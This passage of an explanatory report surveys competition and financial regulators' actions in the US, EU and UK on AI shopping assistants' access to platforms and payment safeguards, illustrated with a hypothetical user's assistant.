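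American competition authorities have challenged Amazon's power over sellers, though not its treatment of agents. The Federal Trade Commission and 22 state attorneys general accuse it of secretly raising prices in its advertising auctions, according to Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus*. Amazon disputes this. If the accusation is right, Amazon makes more from each shopper who sees its pages than it would with honest auctions, so it has more to lose when an agent looks at them instead.

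In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta over a policy that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp's service for businesses while Meta's own assistant stayed available. Meta said that outside chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order access for rivals while the investigation continued, and Meta then offered to admit them in Europe for a fee. In the same year that it defended this restriction to regulators, Meta sent its own agent into Amazon's shop.

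The Commission also began proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its Gemini assistant uses. This access could matter more to an independent assistant than access to any single shop, because an assistant that can't open apps or respond to its user's voice is at a disadvantage everywhere. It would help the assistant reach customers but would not require shops to serve it.

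Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published the guidance that makes businesses answerable for their agents, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. In October 2025 it gave Google's search business a special status that lets the CMA impose rules of conduct on it. The status covered the AI answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, began reviewing how AI could affect consumer finance, including agents that act for customers.

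These authorities have different jobs, and their demands could conflict. A competition authority may tell a platform to admit more agents while a financial regulator wants agents' payments to slow down. Both demands can be met if the rules treat entry and insulation separately. For example, the rules could require a shop to admit Ben's assistant on the same terms as its own, and require every assistant, including the shop's, to wait before making a large payment.

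National rules will still leave gaps. Europe's requirement for two proofs of identity applies fully only when the buyer's and seller's banks are both in Europe. If the thief with the fake hotel listing has his account elsewhere, Ben's bank can still ask Ben to confirm the $300, but it cannot rely on the thief's bank to follow the same rules.
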